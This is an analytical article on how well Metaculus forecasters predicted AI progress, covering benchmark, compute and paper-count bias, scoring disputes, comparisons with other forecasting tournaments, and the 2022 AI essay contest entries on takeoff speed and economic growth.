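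A longer-range version of the few-shot question asked how many papers would appear between the start of 2020 and the start of 2027. The final forecast put 50.7% of the probability above 20,000, the top of the scale (Metaculus, 2020). Seven years at the pace of early 2021 would produce only about 10,400 papers, so the crowd was expecting rapid growth, but the scale was too short to show whether it expected 21,000 papers or 100,000.

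The forecast for the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2030 seems more carefully considered. Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021) had a median of about 50 exaFLOPS. The middle half of the probability lay between 20 and 114 exaFLOPS, and very little lay above the top of the scale.

The number of forecasters is weak evidence of how much effort entrants put into the long-range questions. The long few-shot question attracted 104 people, compared with 74 for the six-month version, but it stayed open until February 2025, long after the tournament's forecasting rounds had ended. A better sign of effort would be how often entrants revised their long-range forecasts during the rounds, or whether they explained them. The comment rule did little to encourage such explanations, because entrants could write all three comments about questions that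 paid. Forecasting Our World in Data encouraged explanations more directly by offering prizes for comments.

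## How accurate were the tournament's forecasts?

By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto compared these answers with the crowd's predictions and found that the crowd did only slightly better than a flat guess. It underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other things.

Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate weighted by track record, as it stood when each question closed. The questions closed between about four months and two years before their answers were known. Prieto worked for the tournament's funder and so had some reason to make the tournament look good, but the results were unflattering. Prieto also warned that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly.

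### How the bias test works

All 69 questions had numeric answers, so each forecast was a probability curve. Prieto measured how much of the curve lay below the true answer. For example, the crowd put 48% of its probability below 744, the actual number of few-shot learning papers in the six months to June 2021, so the answer fell close to the middle of the curve.

If the crowd's probabilities are right, an answer has a 10% chance of landing in the lowest tenth of the curve, a 10% chance of landing in the next tenth, and so on. Over many questions, the answers' positions on the curve, measured from 0 to 1, should be spread evenly. If the crowd guesses too low, too many positions end up near 1, and if it guesses too high, too many end up near 0. An overconfident crowd draws its curves too narrowly, so too many answers land near both ends.

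On some questions, such as those about perplexity, a lower number meant faster progress. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. The crowd's median forecast for the best perplexity on the One Billion Word test in January 2022 was about 21.5. The actual figure was 20.25, and 8% of the crowd's curve lay below it. Prieto reversed these questions, turning 0.08 into 0.92, so that a high position always meant faster progress than the crowd expected.

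Prieto then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the actual spread of positions and a perfectly even one. It showed no significant bias across the 69 questions. The largest gap was about 13 percentage points, and the usual threshold for significance with this many questions is about 16, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did here.

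### High on benchmarks, low on most other measures

The average position differed widely between the four types of question. An unbiased crowd would average about 0.50 on each.

| Type of question | Resolved questions | Average position of the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 |
| Economy | 10 | 0.37 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 0.23 |
| **All** | **69** | **0.44** |

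On 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, AI systems achieved results that were better than the crowd expected, where the crowd had given less than a 25% chance to a result at least as good. If the crowd's probabilities had been accurate, this would have happened on about eight questions. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021) is typical. COCO is a collection of photographs in which a system has to find and label objects. The Community Prediction for the best score in February 2023 was 62.8, and the actual score was 65.4.

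Prieto found that the crowd overestimated computing power and paper counts by a statistically significant amount. The economic forecasts were also slightly high, but chance could explain that. The 32 benchmark questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they covered only 13 measures, most of them repeated from round to round. One unexpectedly good system could therefore produce several surprises.

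The benchmark bias was also smaller for longer-range questions. The average position was 0.77 for the six-month questions, 0.65 for the one-year questions and 0.47 for the two-year questions. In the first round, the crowd often expected the existing record to stand. For COCO in June 2021, the middle half of its forecast ran only from 57.3 to 57.6. A new paper beat that range about a month after the question closed, and the final answer was 58.7. Several years of COCO scores gave forecasters reason to allow for a jump of that size.

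The crowd expected more improvement over two years, but some records hardly moved. The best score on SQuAD2.0, a test of answering questions about short passages, was 90.94 on all three of the tournament's dates. A record can stay the same because researchers have lost interest in the test, so the unchanged score is poor evidence that AI stopped improving at reading. The safest conclusion is that the crowd underestimated benchmark progress over periods of up to about a year.

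By contrast, the crowd's median was too high for 15 of the 17 paper counts, mostly because forecasters expected rapid growth to continue. For papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, the median was 9,582 and the actual count was 8,066.

The largest misses on computing power concerned the price of graphics cards. The crowd expected the best card in January 2022 to deliver about 69 points of graphics performance per dollar, but it delivered 23. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up. Prieto thought these temporary causes greatly weakened the evidence of bias on computing power. Without the two graphics-card questions, though, the average position on computing power would rise only to 0.30.

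Some of the forecasts were also too confident. Of the 69 answers, 14 fell in the lowest tenth of the curve, about twice as many as there should have been, and 24 fell between the 10% mark and the median. These results do not support Prieto's claim that when the crowd was too optimistic, the answer was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth than between the 10% mark and the median.

These results could mean that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. Prieto raised this possibility but doubted it, partly because supercomputer speeds and paper counts may be poor indicators of AI progress. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so by mid-2023 the period they cover already felt different from the present.

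Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, asked whether the benchmark bias was real or a statistical accident. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but expected forecasters to learn from the error. Metaculus then opened a question on whether the Community Prediction would continue to be too low. Forecasters could stake their scores on whether the bias would continue and, if they believed it would, correct their other forecasts.

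### How much better than a flat guess?

The tournament's average log score was 0.701, where 0 is the score of a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the question's range. The average for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus was 2.17, and the average for the smaller 2019–20 series that preceded the tournament was 1.766.

A log score is easier to picture when converted into the ratio of the probability the crowd put near the answer to the probability a flat curve would have put there. The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm, which Prieto did not state. Metaculus (2022) announced that its tournament leaderboards were switching from base 2 to the natural logarithm, but Prieto later explained the score to a reader in terms of base 2, so the table gives both versions.

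| Questions | Average log score | Ratio if base 2 | Ratio if natural |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tournament (69 questions) | 0.701 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2019–20 series (11 numeric questions) | 1.766 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| All numeric questions on Metaculus | 2.17 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

In either base, the tournament crowd put at most about twice as much probability near the answer as a flat guess. But four of the 69 questions accounted for half of the total score, and without them the average drops to 0.37. Two of the four were about a video game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the answer lay exactly at the bottom edge of the permitted range and the crowd had put much of its probability close by. Leaving out only the two graphics-card questions instead raises the average to 0.93. The median of 0.868 is a more reliable summary of how the crowd did on a typical question.

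About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat curve, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance. Mühlbacher objected that even excellent forecasters can have a success rate of about 70%. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two fair dice will beat a flat guess over the 11 possible sums only two times out of three. The rest of the time, the dice land on a sum such as 2 or 12, to which even a perfect forecaster gives a low probability.

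Prieto replied that anyone with a better starting point than a flat curve should use that for comparison, but had assumed that none was available. For benchmark questions, the existing record plus its recent rate of improvement was an obvious candidate. A flat curve is also easier to beat when the question's author sets a wide range. Doubling the range while leaving the forecast unchanged adds 0.69 to the score in natural logarithms, or 1 in base 2. That increase is about as large as the tournament's average score, so the comparison with other questions on the site depends heavily on how their authors chose the ranges.

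Timing also complicates the comparison. Mühlbacher pointed out that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved. This is unusual for Metaculus, where forecasters can often keep updating until shortly before the answer is known. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 doesn't show that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects.

The comparison with the 2019–20 series is no more reliable, because it uses 11 numeric questions. The top users and AI safety experts who took part may have been better forecasters, or their questions may have been easier. On the 23 yes/no questions in that series, Prieto found very weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. The best estimate was that their log-odds should have been about twice as far from zero, which would turn a 70% forecast into about 85%, but the uncertainty range included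 no correction.

### Longer forecasts and larger crowds

Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the time between a question's closing date and its answer increased, even after allowing for the type of question. But the estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring about long-range forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 per day, or 0.73 in either direction over a year, which is more than the crowd's average score. An extra year could therefore have eliminated the crowd's advantage over a flat guess without this analysis detecting it. The shortest gap was about four months, so the analysis can't show how accurate forecasts are in the last few weeks before an answer.

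The number of forecasters made no detectable difference to accuracy either. The questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, and Prieto suggested that adding people beyond the first 25 or so brings little benefit. An earlier Metaculus analysis had found that larger crowds were more accurate, but those crowds grew over time, and later forecasters also had more information.

### The argument over Metaculus's record on AI

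Prieto's was one of several attempts to judge how well Metaculus forecasts AI. In July 2021, Dillon had looked at 64 resolved AI questions, using the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life so that late news would not make the crowd look more accurate. On 41 yes/no questions, most of them about whether some development would happen by a given date, the crowd's median forecasts implied that about 17 developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions unrelated, there was about a 2.5% chance of a total that low. But a slow year for AI could affect many questions at once, which makes the low total less surprising.

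Dillon also looked at 16 numeric questions. Eight answers implied faster progress than the crowd expected and eight implied slower progress. Only two fell in the middle half of the crowd's forecast, where about eight would be expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. Dillon saw weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress, but the evidence that it was overconfident on numeric questions is stronger.

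A more public dispute began in March 2023, when Grilo (2023) reported in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 for all questions. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random. Grilo also noted that the Metaculus Prediction scored a much better 0.168 in the same category, and that Metaculus filed some AI questions under other headings.

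Metaculus responded with its own analysis, by Mühlbacher and two colleagues. They pooled the 64 resolved yes/no questions from all of the site's AI categories and found a Brier score of 0.207 for the Community Prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction.

The two sides mostly disagreed about which questions to count. In a follow-up using data from April, *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* (2023), Grilo calculated an average of 0.234 for the 46 questions in the original category and 0.210 for all 64, which implies that the other 18 averaged about 0.15. Metaculus had good reason to include them, since they were also about AI. But with a sample this small, adding a few questions can change the conclusion.

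Even 0.207 is a modest score. Grilo calculated that a forecaster who gave 54% to the correct answer every time would score about the same. Metaculus argued that AI questions are probably harder than most, and that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on a question whose true odds lie between 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

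That supports the crowd's calibration, but calibrated forecasts can still contain little information. Someone who knows only that half of a set of questions will resolve yes can answer 50% to all of them and be perfectly calibrated. Grilo's follow-up measured this more directly by comparing the Community Prediction with a simple rule based only on how other questions in the same categories had resolved. The crowd's forecasts contained some information about AI, but much less than its forecasts across the whole site. On AI questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.210 and the rule 0.248 (lower is better), an improvement of about 15%. Across the whole site, the Community Prediction scored 0.127 and the rule 0.247, an improvement of about 49%.

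The Community Prediction's early forecasts on AI were its least useful. Grilo found that it scored 0.240 six months before an AI question resolved and 0.254 a year before. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives good forecasters more weight, did better, scoring 0.119 and 0.107 at the same points. These figures come from only 21 questions at six months and 13 at a year, but they suggest that the weighting helped a lot on yes/no questions about AI.

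Grilo also looked for traits of the AI questions that the crowd got wrong, and found that the crowd did worse when its forecasts moved more than the news seemed to justify. This was the only one of 17 relationships to pass the usual test for significance, and chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is too weak to guide forecasting.

None of these Brier scores includes a question from the tournament, which had no resolved yes/no questions. Metaculus's reply also covered 88 numeric questions, including those in the tournament's category. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a numeric question into a series of yes/no questions ("Will the answer be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, the Metaculus Prediction 0.103 and a flat guess 0.172, where lower is better. Metaculus put the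 probability of beating the flat guess by luck at less than 0.1%.

This is stronger evidence of skill than anything in the yes/no results, and it agrees with Prieto's finding that the crowd beat a flat curve. Prieto may have picked the weaker aggregate, since on numeric AI questions the Community Prediction's log score was 0.969, against 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. Mühlbacher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by making forecasts more extreme.

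### Forecasters elsewhere also underestimated benchmarks

A separate contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provides a check on Prieto's finding about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the tournament's first results. The institute brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier contests. By the time of that report, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

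AI progress surprised both groups. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. For the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the figures were 7.2% and 25%. For the result on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages, they were 20.1% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

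These misses are larger than most of those in the Metaculus tournament and go in the same direction. They were made by different people forecasting different tests, so the benchmark bias on Metaculus is less likely to have been an accident. They also suggest that the bias could return over longer periods when researchers are still competing on a test.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but across the whole tournament the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Metaculus results suggest that extending the trend would have improved forecasts on tests like COCO and worsened them on paper counts, where growth slowed.

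The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. This makes it hard to use short-term scores to decide whose long-term forecasts about AI to trust.

Forecasts for 2025 were closer on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest. The first five rows below are benchmarks for research, programming, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics.

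| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

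The respondents got two benchmarks almost exactly right, were too low on two and too high on one. Their biggest economic error was underestimating AI companies' revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even with a correct one, growth at the top of the range many respondents expected would have led to only $19.2 billion. In the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, economic forecasts were a little too high. A stock price depends on much besides AI, and AI companies' revenue is a more direct measure of how much people use it.

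The survey does not show that Metaculus's own crowd has improved. AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People who expect such rapid change are less likely to underestimate AI's test scores for the next year.

### The questions that were still open in 2023

Prieto's analysis left 42 of the tournament's questions unscored, and nobody appears to have published a later tally. Many of those questions were long-range, so the published accuracy record covers forecasts only up to about two years ahead.

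Two of the long-range questions are due to resolve in mid-December 2026. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) concerns a combined measure of how well AI systems recognise images. The 79 forecasters' median was 204, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 176 to 247. The index rose from 120.9 in June 2021 to 128.9 in February 2023. At that rate, it would reach only about 148, and the crowd would have greatly overestimated a benchmark, which it has rarely done.

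Metaculus also asked how accurately a system would recognise a new kind of object after seeing one example, using the miniImageNet test. The median forecast among 35 forecasters was 91%, with a 20% chance of more than 94%. The record in February 2023 was 86.1%, and the same rate of improvement would bring it to about 89%. The question counts only models that had no extra training data, which excludes most of today's large general-purpose systems. The result could therefore be low even if AI is far better at recognising images than anyone expected in 2021.

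## What did the AI essay contests add to the numbers?

Nobody can yet score most of the tournament's long-range forecasts. Metaculus also acknowledged in *AI Progress Essay Contest*, its Q&A for prospective entrants, that a probability often doesn't explain what is pushing it up or down, or what anyone should do about it. Forecasters sometimes covered both in their comments, but Metaculus didn't directly reward them for it.

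Metaculus offered prizes for Fortified Essays, which include quantified forecasts and build their arguments from forecasting questions. Writers explain the reasoning behind their forecasts and what would follow if the forecasts came true, and they can also recommend what to do.

### The 2022 contest

Metaculus accepted essays from February 8 to April 16, 2022. The contest awarded the Dreyfus Prize promised in 2020 as part of the tournament, with $6,500 for five places. The prize is named after Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote about the limits of AI. Each essay had to include at least three forecasts from a list of related questions and be at most 3,000 words, excluding notes.

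Quality made up two thirds of the mark and relevance one third. The theme was the medium- and long-term future of AI, especially transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. The contest page showed photographs of three judges, with the file names "jack", "owain" and "tamay". The last two are probably Owain Evans, from the tournament's advisory board, and Tamay Besiroglu, who had led Metaculus in 2020.

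The organisers suggested seven topics, including whether more computing power would be enough for human-level performance, how quickly algorithms improve, what would happen if progress in chips stalled, and how much of the field would work on safety. None of the seven was about regulation, war or crime.

Metaculus received over 20 entries and chose five winning essays by four people. Ege Erdil wrote two of them. Metaculus had announced in December 2020 that each participant could enter only once, but the 2022 rules did not repeat that limit.

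The judging criteria included drawing on the tournament's predictions, but at least four of the winners relied mainly on other Metaculus questions, about the arrival of AGI, economic growth and AI milestones. Those questions were closer than counts of research papers to what people wanted to know about AI, but the essays did little to explain the tournament's own results.

### How fast would AI change the economy?

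People who study AI risk call the period between human-level AI and superintelligence "takeoff". Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022) estimates its length with a model of hyperbolic growth. Each doubling in this model takes less time than the one before, rather than the same time as in exponential growth, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Real growth can't be infinite, so the date only marks when growth would be too fast for the model to describe.

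Erdil's equation is dx/dt = r·x^(1+B), where x is the AI output that goes into improving AI, as a multiple of world output in 2022. B sets how strongly growth speeds up, and r sets the overall pace. The time from x₀ to the limit is x₀^(−B) ÷ (B × r).

Erdil used 0.5 for B, a value the researcher David Roodman had found by fitting a similar model to the history of the world economy. He estimated r from the AI industry. Investment in 2021 was about $100 billion, or a thousandth of world output, and yearly AI revenue rose from about $50 billion to $60 billion, an increase equal to a ten-thousandth of world output. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.001^1.5 gives an r of about 3.

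If AGI arrived at once and the world spent its entire output on improving it, x₀ would be 1 and the limit would come after 1 ÷ (0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. Erdil thought this unrealistic because such spending would drive up the price of chips and everything else AI needs. He then ran a simulation with uncertainty in each input. The median result was three months, and the middle half ran from one month to a year.

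The contest announcement highlighted the three months but not an assumption behind them. Erdil's median estimate was that the world economy would be about 90 times its 2022 size when AGI arrives. If the economy doubled every 20 years, that would take about 130 years. In his model, a richer world can invest more in AI, so takeoff is faster if AGI arrives later. The table uses his median values for everything else, including about 7% of world output going into AI.

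| Size of the world economy when AGI arrives | Time to the limit |
|---|---:|
| 90 times its 2022 size (Erdil's median) | 3 months |
| $165 trillion (later crowd forecast) | 2 years |
| The same as in 2022 | 2.6 years |

The crowd forecast comes from 52 people who answered a related contest question, Barnett's *What will be the real world GDP*. When Erdil ran his simulation with the crowd's expectations in 2022, he got a median of one year. By October 2026, the crowd's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. The economy will then be much closer to its 2022 size than to 90 times that size, so Erdil's formula now implies a takeoff of a couple of years rather than three months.

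The pace r is also less certain than it looks, because it is calculated using B. If B is 0.4, the same revenue figures give an r of 1.6, and the eight-month estimate becomes 19 months. If B is 0.6, r is 6.3 and the estimate falls to about three months. Erdil's simulation let r vary widely but drew r and B separately, so it left out this link. Revenue, which measures what customers pay, is also only a rough stand-in for how much AI helps to improve AI.

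In a second version of the model, AI takes over AI research gradually. Growth becomes hyperbolic once AI's share of the research passes a threshold, which is two thirds if B is 0.5. In most of Erdil's simulations, people could see AGI coming a year or two ahead, and the world economy typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the limit. He gave a 50% chance that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed this as a test of slow takeoff.

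Erdil wanted data on how AI's role in its own development changes over time, and some now exists. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's employees estimated in surveys that AI sped up coding by a factor of 1.25 and then, seven months later, by a factor of 4. Employees probably overestimate this, as the update notes, and coding is only one part of AI research. But AI was already speeding up its own development while the world economy grew at ordinary rates, which fits the gradual version of the model better than a sudden jump.

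Erdil continued this work with Besiroglu at Epoch AI. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. It weighs nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, which the contest essay had mostly left out.

### Did the crowd expect slow and fast takeoff at once?

In *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn tried to find out what Metaculus forecasters as a group believed about takeoff. He defined a fast takeoff as less than two years between AGI and superintelligence. Forecasters answered two questions directly about that gap, and their median forecasts were 13.5 months and about 7 months, both clearly fast by his definition.

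The crowd's median date for AGI was 2042 under an easier definition and 2057 under a harder one. The questions about the gap between AGI and superintelligence used the easier definition. Adding the forecast gap of 13.5 months to 2042 gives a superintelligence in 2043, about 14 years before AGI under the harder definition, even though a superintelligence would have to meet that definition too. Hobbhahn called this a clear contradiction.

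But medians don't add up in this way. One person could consistently hold all three of these beliefs:

| Chance | Easier AGI | Harder AGI and superintelligence | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 49% | 2035 | 2065 | 30 years |
| 2% | 2042 | 2043 | 1 year |
| 49% | 2056 | 2057 | 1 year |

The medians here are 2042 for the easier AGI, 2057 for the harder one and one year for the gap. A forecaster who held all three would have to believe that an early AGI improves slowly and a late one quickly. Erdil's model has a much weaker version of this tendency. If the world economy doubled between 2035 and 2056, the takeoff in his model would become only about 30% shorter. Hobbhahn's own explanations are more likely, including that different groups answered the questions. So the crowd's answers were probably inconsistent, but the medians alone don't prove it.

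The economic questions also seemed to imply a slow takeoff. The crowd gave a 70% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. Its median date for output to be 30% above every previous year's level was 2098, long after its dates for AGI. These two answers would also be consistent if the crowd gave AGI a 71% chance of arriving by 2083, since a 70% chance of such growth within the next 15 years would make the overall chance by 2098 about 50%.

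Hobbhahn's other examples are harder to reconcile with fast takeoff. The crowd's median was 2192 for the first Nobel Prize won by an AI and 2224 for large-scale automation. He pointed out that Nobel committees are slow and follow old rules, but that doesn't explain the late date for automation. Hobbhahn concluded that the questions taken together were mild evidence against a fast takeoff and that small changes in wording could lead to completely different answers. The essay is useful mainly for this comparison across questions, which no single forecast could have provided.

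The crowd's latest median date for the first general AI system is more than 11 years earlier than even the 2042 previously forecast for the easier version of the question. A later snapshot of Barnett's question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* shows 57% from 165 forecasters, down from the 70% that Hobbhahn cited. We can't infer from either change how long takeoff will last.

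### Does economic history make rapid change unlikely?

Erdil's *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022), his other winning essay, is about when growth might speed up. It builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, who divided economic history into phases of foraging, farming and industry. World output doubled about 8.9 times in the foraging phase and 7.5 times in the farming phase, and has doubled about 10 times so far in the industrial phase.

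Erdil assumed that every doubling has the same unknown chance of ending the current phase, and started with a standard "uninformative" prior, which assumes as little as possible about that chance. The history contains two endings in 8.9 + 7.5 + 10 = 26.4 doublings. Under these assumptions, the chance that the industrial phase ends within the next *n* doublings is 1 − (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + *n*))². That chance is about 14% for two doublings, and the median wait until the phase ends is about 11 doublings.

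To justify raising a 14% forecast to something more urgent, such as 50%, evidence from AI itself would have to be about six times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A 14% chance means odds of 0.14 to 0.86, or about 0.16 to 1, and multiplying those odds by about 6 makes them even. This multiplier is called a Bayes factor. A positive result on a medical test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 15% of healthy people has a Bayes factor of 6.

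Someone who expects a new phase within two doublings must therefore think that what we see today would be six times more likely if the new phase were that close than if it were not. Erdil judged that AI progress up to 2022 was much weaker evidence than this.

The factor of 6 is the Bayes factor needed to expect faster growth within two doublings, or about 40 years, since Erdil put one doubling at about 20 years. The contest announcement gave the period as about 20 years. His model puts the chance of faster growth within 20 years at only 7%, so the evidence would need a Bayes factor of about 13.

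The choice of model is more doubtful than the arithmetic, and it has a large effect on the answer because there are only two completed phases to learn from. Erdil also tried a distribution that allows for extremely long phases, which gives about a 5% chance of two doublings and raises the required factor to about 20. He preferred the first version because the second gives significant weight to the possibility of thousands of doublings, which may be physically impossible.

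Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* questioned whether there had been distinct phases. One argued that growth had sped up continuously, because larger populations produce more ideas, and that AI workers could restart this process. Another cited estimates that Britain's economy grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, fast enough to double in about 115 years, while a typical farming society took more than 1,000. If Britain was growing that fast long before it had factories, it's hard to say when the farming phase ended. Erdil conceded that these figures were evidence against his model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

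His two essays are also hard to reconcile. The first takes its value of B from a hyperbolic model of economic history. In the discussion of the second, Erdil wrote that hyperbolic growth does not fit that history well at all, and that a hyperbolic path after AI "just seems like wishful thinking to me". If this objection is right, there is less reason to trust the first essay's value of B and the three-month takeoff that depends on it.

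Nothing up to 2026 has settled the growth forecast, since Erdil expected clear signs of a new phase to appear less than a decade before it began. But the evidence about AI has become much stronger since 2022, so his judgement that the evidence then fell far short of a factor of 6 needs reassessing. The factor itself is still a matter of opinion, because nobody can measure how often worlds like this one are close to a new phase.

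### What if transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2050?

The forecaster steven0461 approached the subject from the other side and sketched a dozen futures without transformative AI by 2050. The three most likely, according to Metaculus, were these:

- In "Hard AI" (21%), building a transformative system takes far more computing power than expected.
- In "Stabilized World" (16%), regulators and others coordinate to prevent or delay big investments in advanced AI.
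- In "Ruined World" (14%), some other catastrophe happens first.

These probabilities assume that transformative AI does not arrive by 2050. In October 2026 the crowd gave general AI about a 25% chance of arriving after October 2036. Even if transformative AI failed to arrive by 2050 in all of those cases, the overall chance of Hard AI would be only about 5%. This is a rough estimate because general AI and transformative AI are not quite the same thing.

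The list is still useful because it separates slow technology from political choice and disaster. Metaculus' later question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) has five options for 2050, and 220 forecasters put 12% on "AI-Fizzle". There is no separate option for a world where people deliberately hold AI back or one ruined by a different catastrophe, so the forecasts don't show which of steven0461's reasons forecasters find most convincing.

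### Had AI progress surprised forecasters?

The fifth essay, AABoyles's *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (2022), reviewed past forecasts. It started from a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI listing tasks that had once been very difficult for AI. AABoyles looked up what Metaculus forecasters had expected for each of these tasks and for four others that AI had not fully mastered.

| Field | Was the crowd surprised? |
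|---|---|
| StarCraft | Yes |
| Programming | Yes |
| Image generation | Somewhat |
| Protein folding | No |
| Poker with three or more players | No |
| Winograd schemas | No |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Not yet known, but probably not |
| Physical tasks | Not yet known |
| School tests | Not yet known |

StarCraft is the clearest case. Before the AI system AlphaStar played a professional player in January 2019, the crowd thought an AI was 18 months away from beating one. When AlphaStar won, the crowd's predicted date was still six months away.

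Other verdicts reflect problems with the questions more than progress in AI. Metaculus's main protein-folding questions set the target at a score of 90, but the AI system AlphaFold 2 had already reached 87, so reaching 90 would have been little surprise. For image generation, AABoyles had to rely on a question about whether the manga magazine Shonen Jump would publish work credited to an AI. The questions on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, depended on competitions that the organisers cancelled.

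AABoyles warned against counting the yeses, because the essay had no fixed definition of surprise. The essay also drew most of its fields from a list of AI's successes, so it was more likely to include progress that came early than progress that came late. Prieto's later analysis of the tournament avoided this second problem, because the organisers had chosen the questions in advance, and its results were more mixed.

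AABoyles concluded that AI could surprise forecasters again, and that conclusion has held up well. In 2022 AABoyles could still write that Codex, OpenAI's programming system, rarely produced working code for anything complicated. One later surprise was AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

### From essays to paid comments

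One way to test whether an argument adds to a forecast is to see whether it changes anyone's mind. *Impactful Forecasting Prize results and reflections* describes a separate contest for written-up forecasts in early 2022, which gave RyanBeck $1,500 for an analysis of whether genetic engineering would raise IQ by at least 10 points by 2050. After reading the analysis, one judge lowered their forecast from 56% to 50% and felt much surer of their forecast. Metaculus reported no before-and-after figures when it announced the winners of its essay contest.

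Open Philanthropy's own AI Worldviews Contest offered far more money for essays that might change its views on the timing and dangers of transformative AI. It drew 135 entries and paid $225,000 for six of them, according to Jason Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft told a reader of the announcement that the entries had not changed the judges' views very much overall.

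At Metaculus, prize money for written reasoning shifted towards comments. In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published AI Pathways, which describes two scenarios for the future of AI. In one, people keep control of powerful AI tools, and in the other, a decentralised world concentrates on defensive technology. The institute worked with Metaculus on questions about milestones in each scenario and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments.

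Metaculus advertised the prize on August 19, with a deadline of November 1, and on August 20 it launched a feature called Comments of the Week. The Metaculus Cup, a regular contest on current events, also set aside money for the ten best comments, and a later tournament on AI and jobs had a comment prize. Metaculus also requires each bot in its 2026 bot forecasting tournament to explain its reasoning in a comment with every forecast.

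Comments have a practical advantage over essays because they appear beside an open question, where other forecasters can use them straight away. The AI Pathways prize also paid people to share information they might otherwise have kept from rivals. But a comment usually concerns a single question, whereas Hobbhahn's most useful finding came from comparing more than ten. A prize for comments on individual questions gives people little reason to make such comparisons.

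## What do the questions on computing power, chips and spending ask?

One of the topics Metaculus suggested for its essay contest was whether more computing power would be enough for human-level AI. Its forecasters had already been making predictions about computing power since at least January 2019, when Metaculus opened *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019). Avogadro's number is about 6×10²³. The 68 forecasters gave a 70% chance that someone would train an AI system with that many calculations by the end of the year, but the question resolved as no. Even GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took only about half as many.

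Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOPs, that computers perform while a model learns from its data. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* describes OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Anyone who expected that pace to continue had good reason to answer yes in early 2019.

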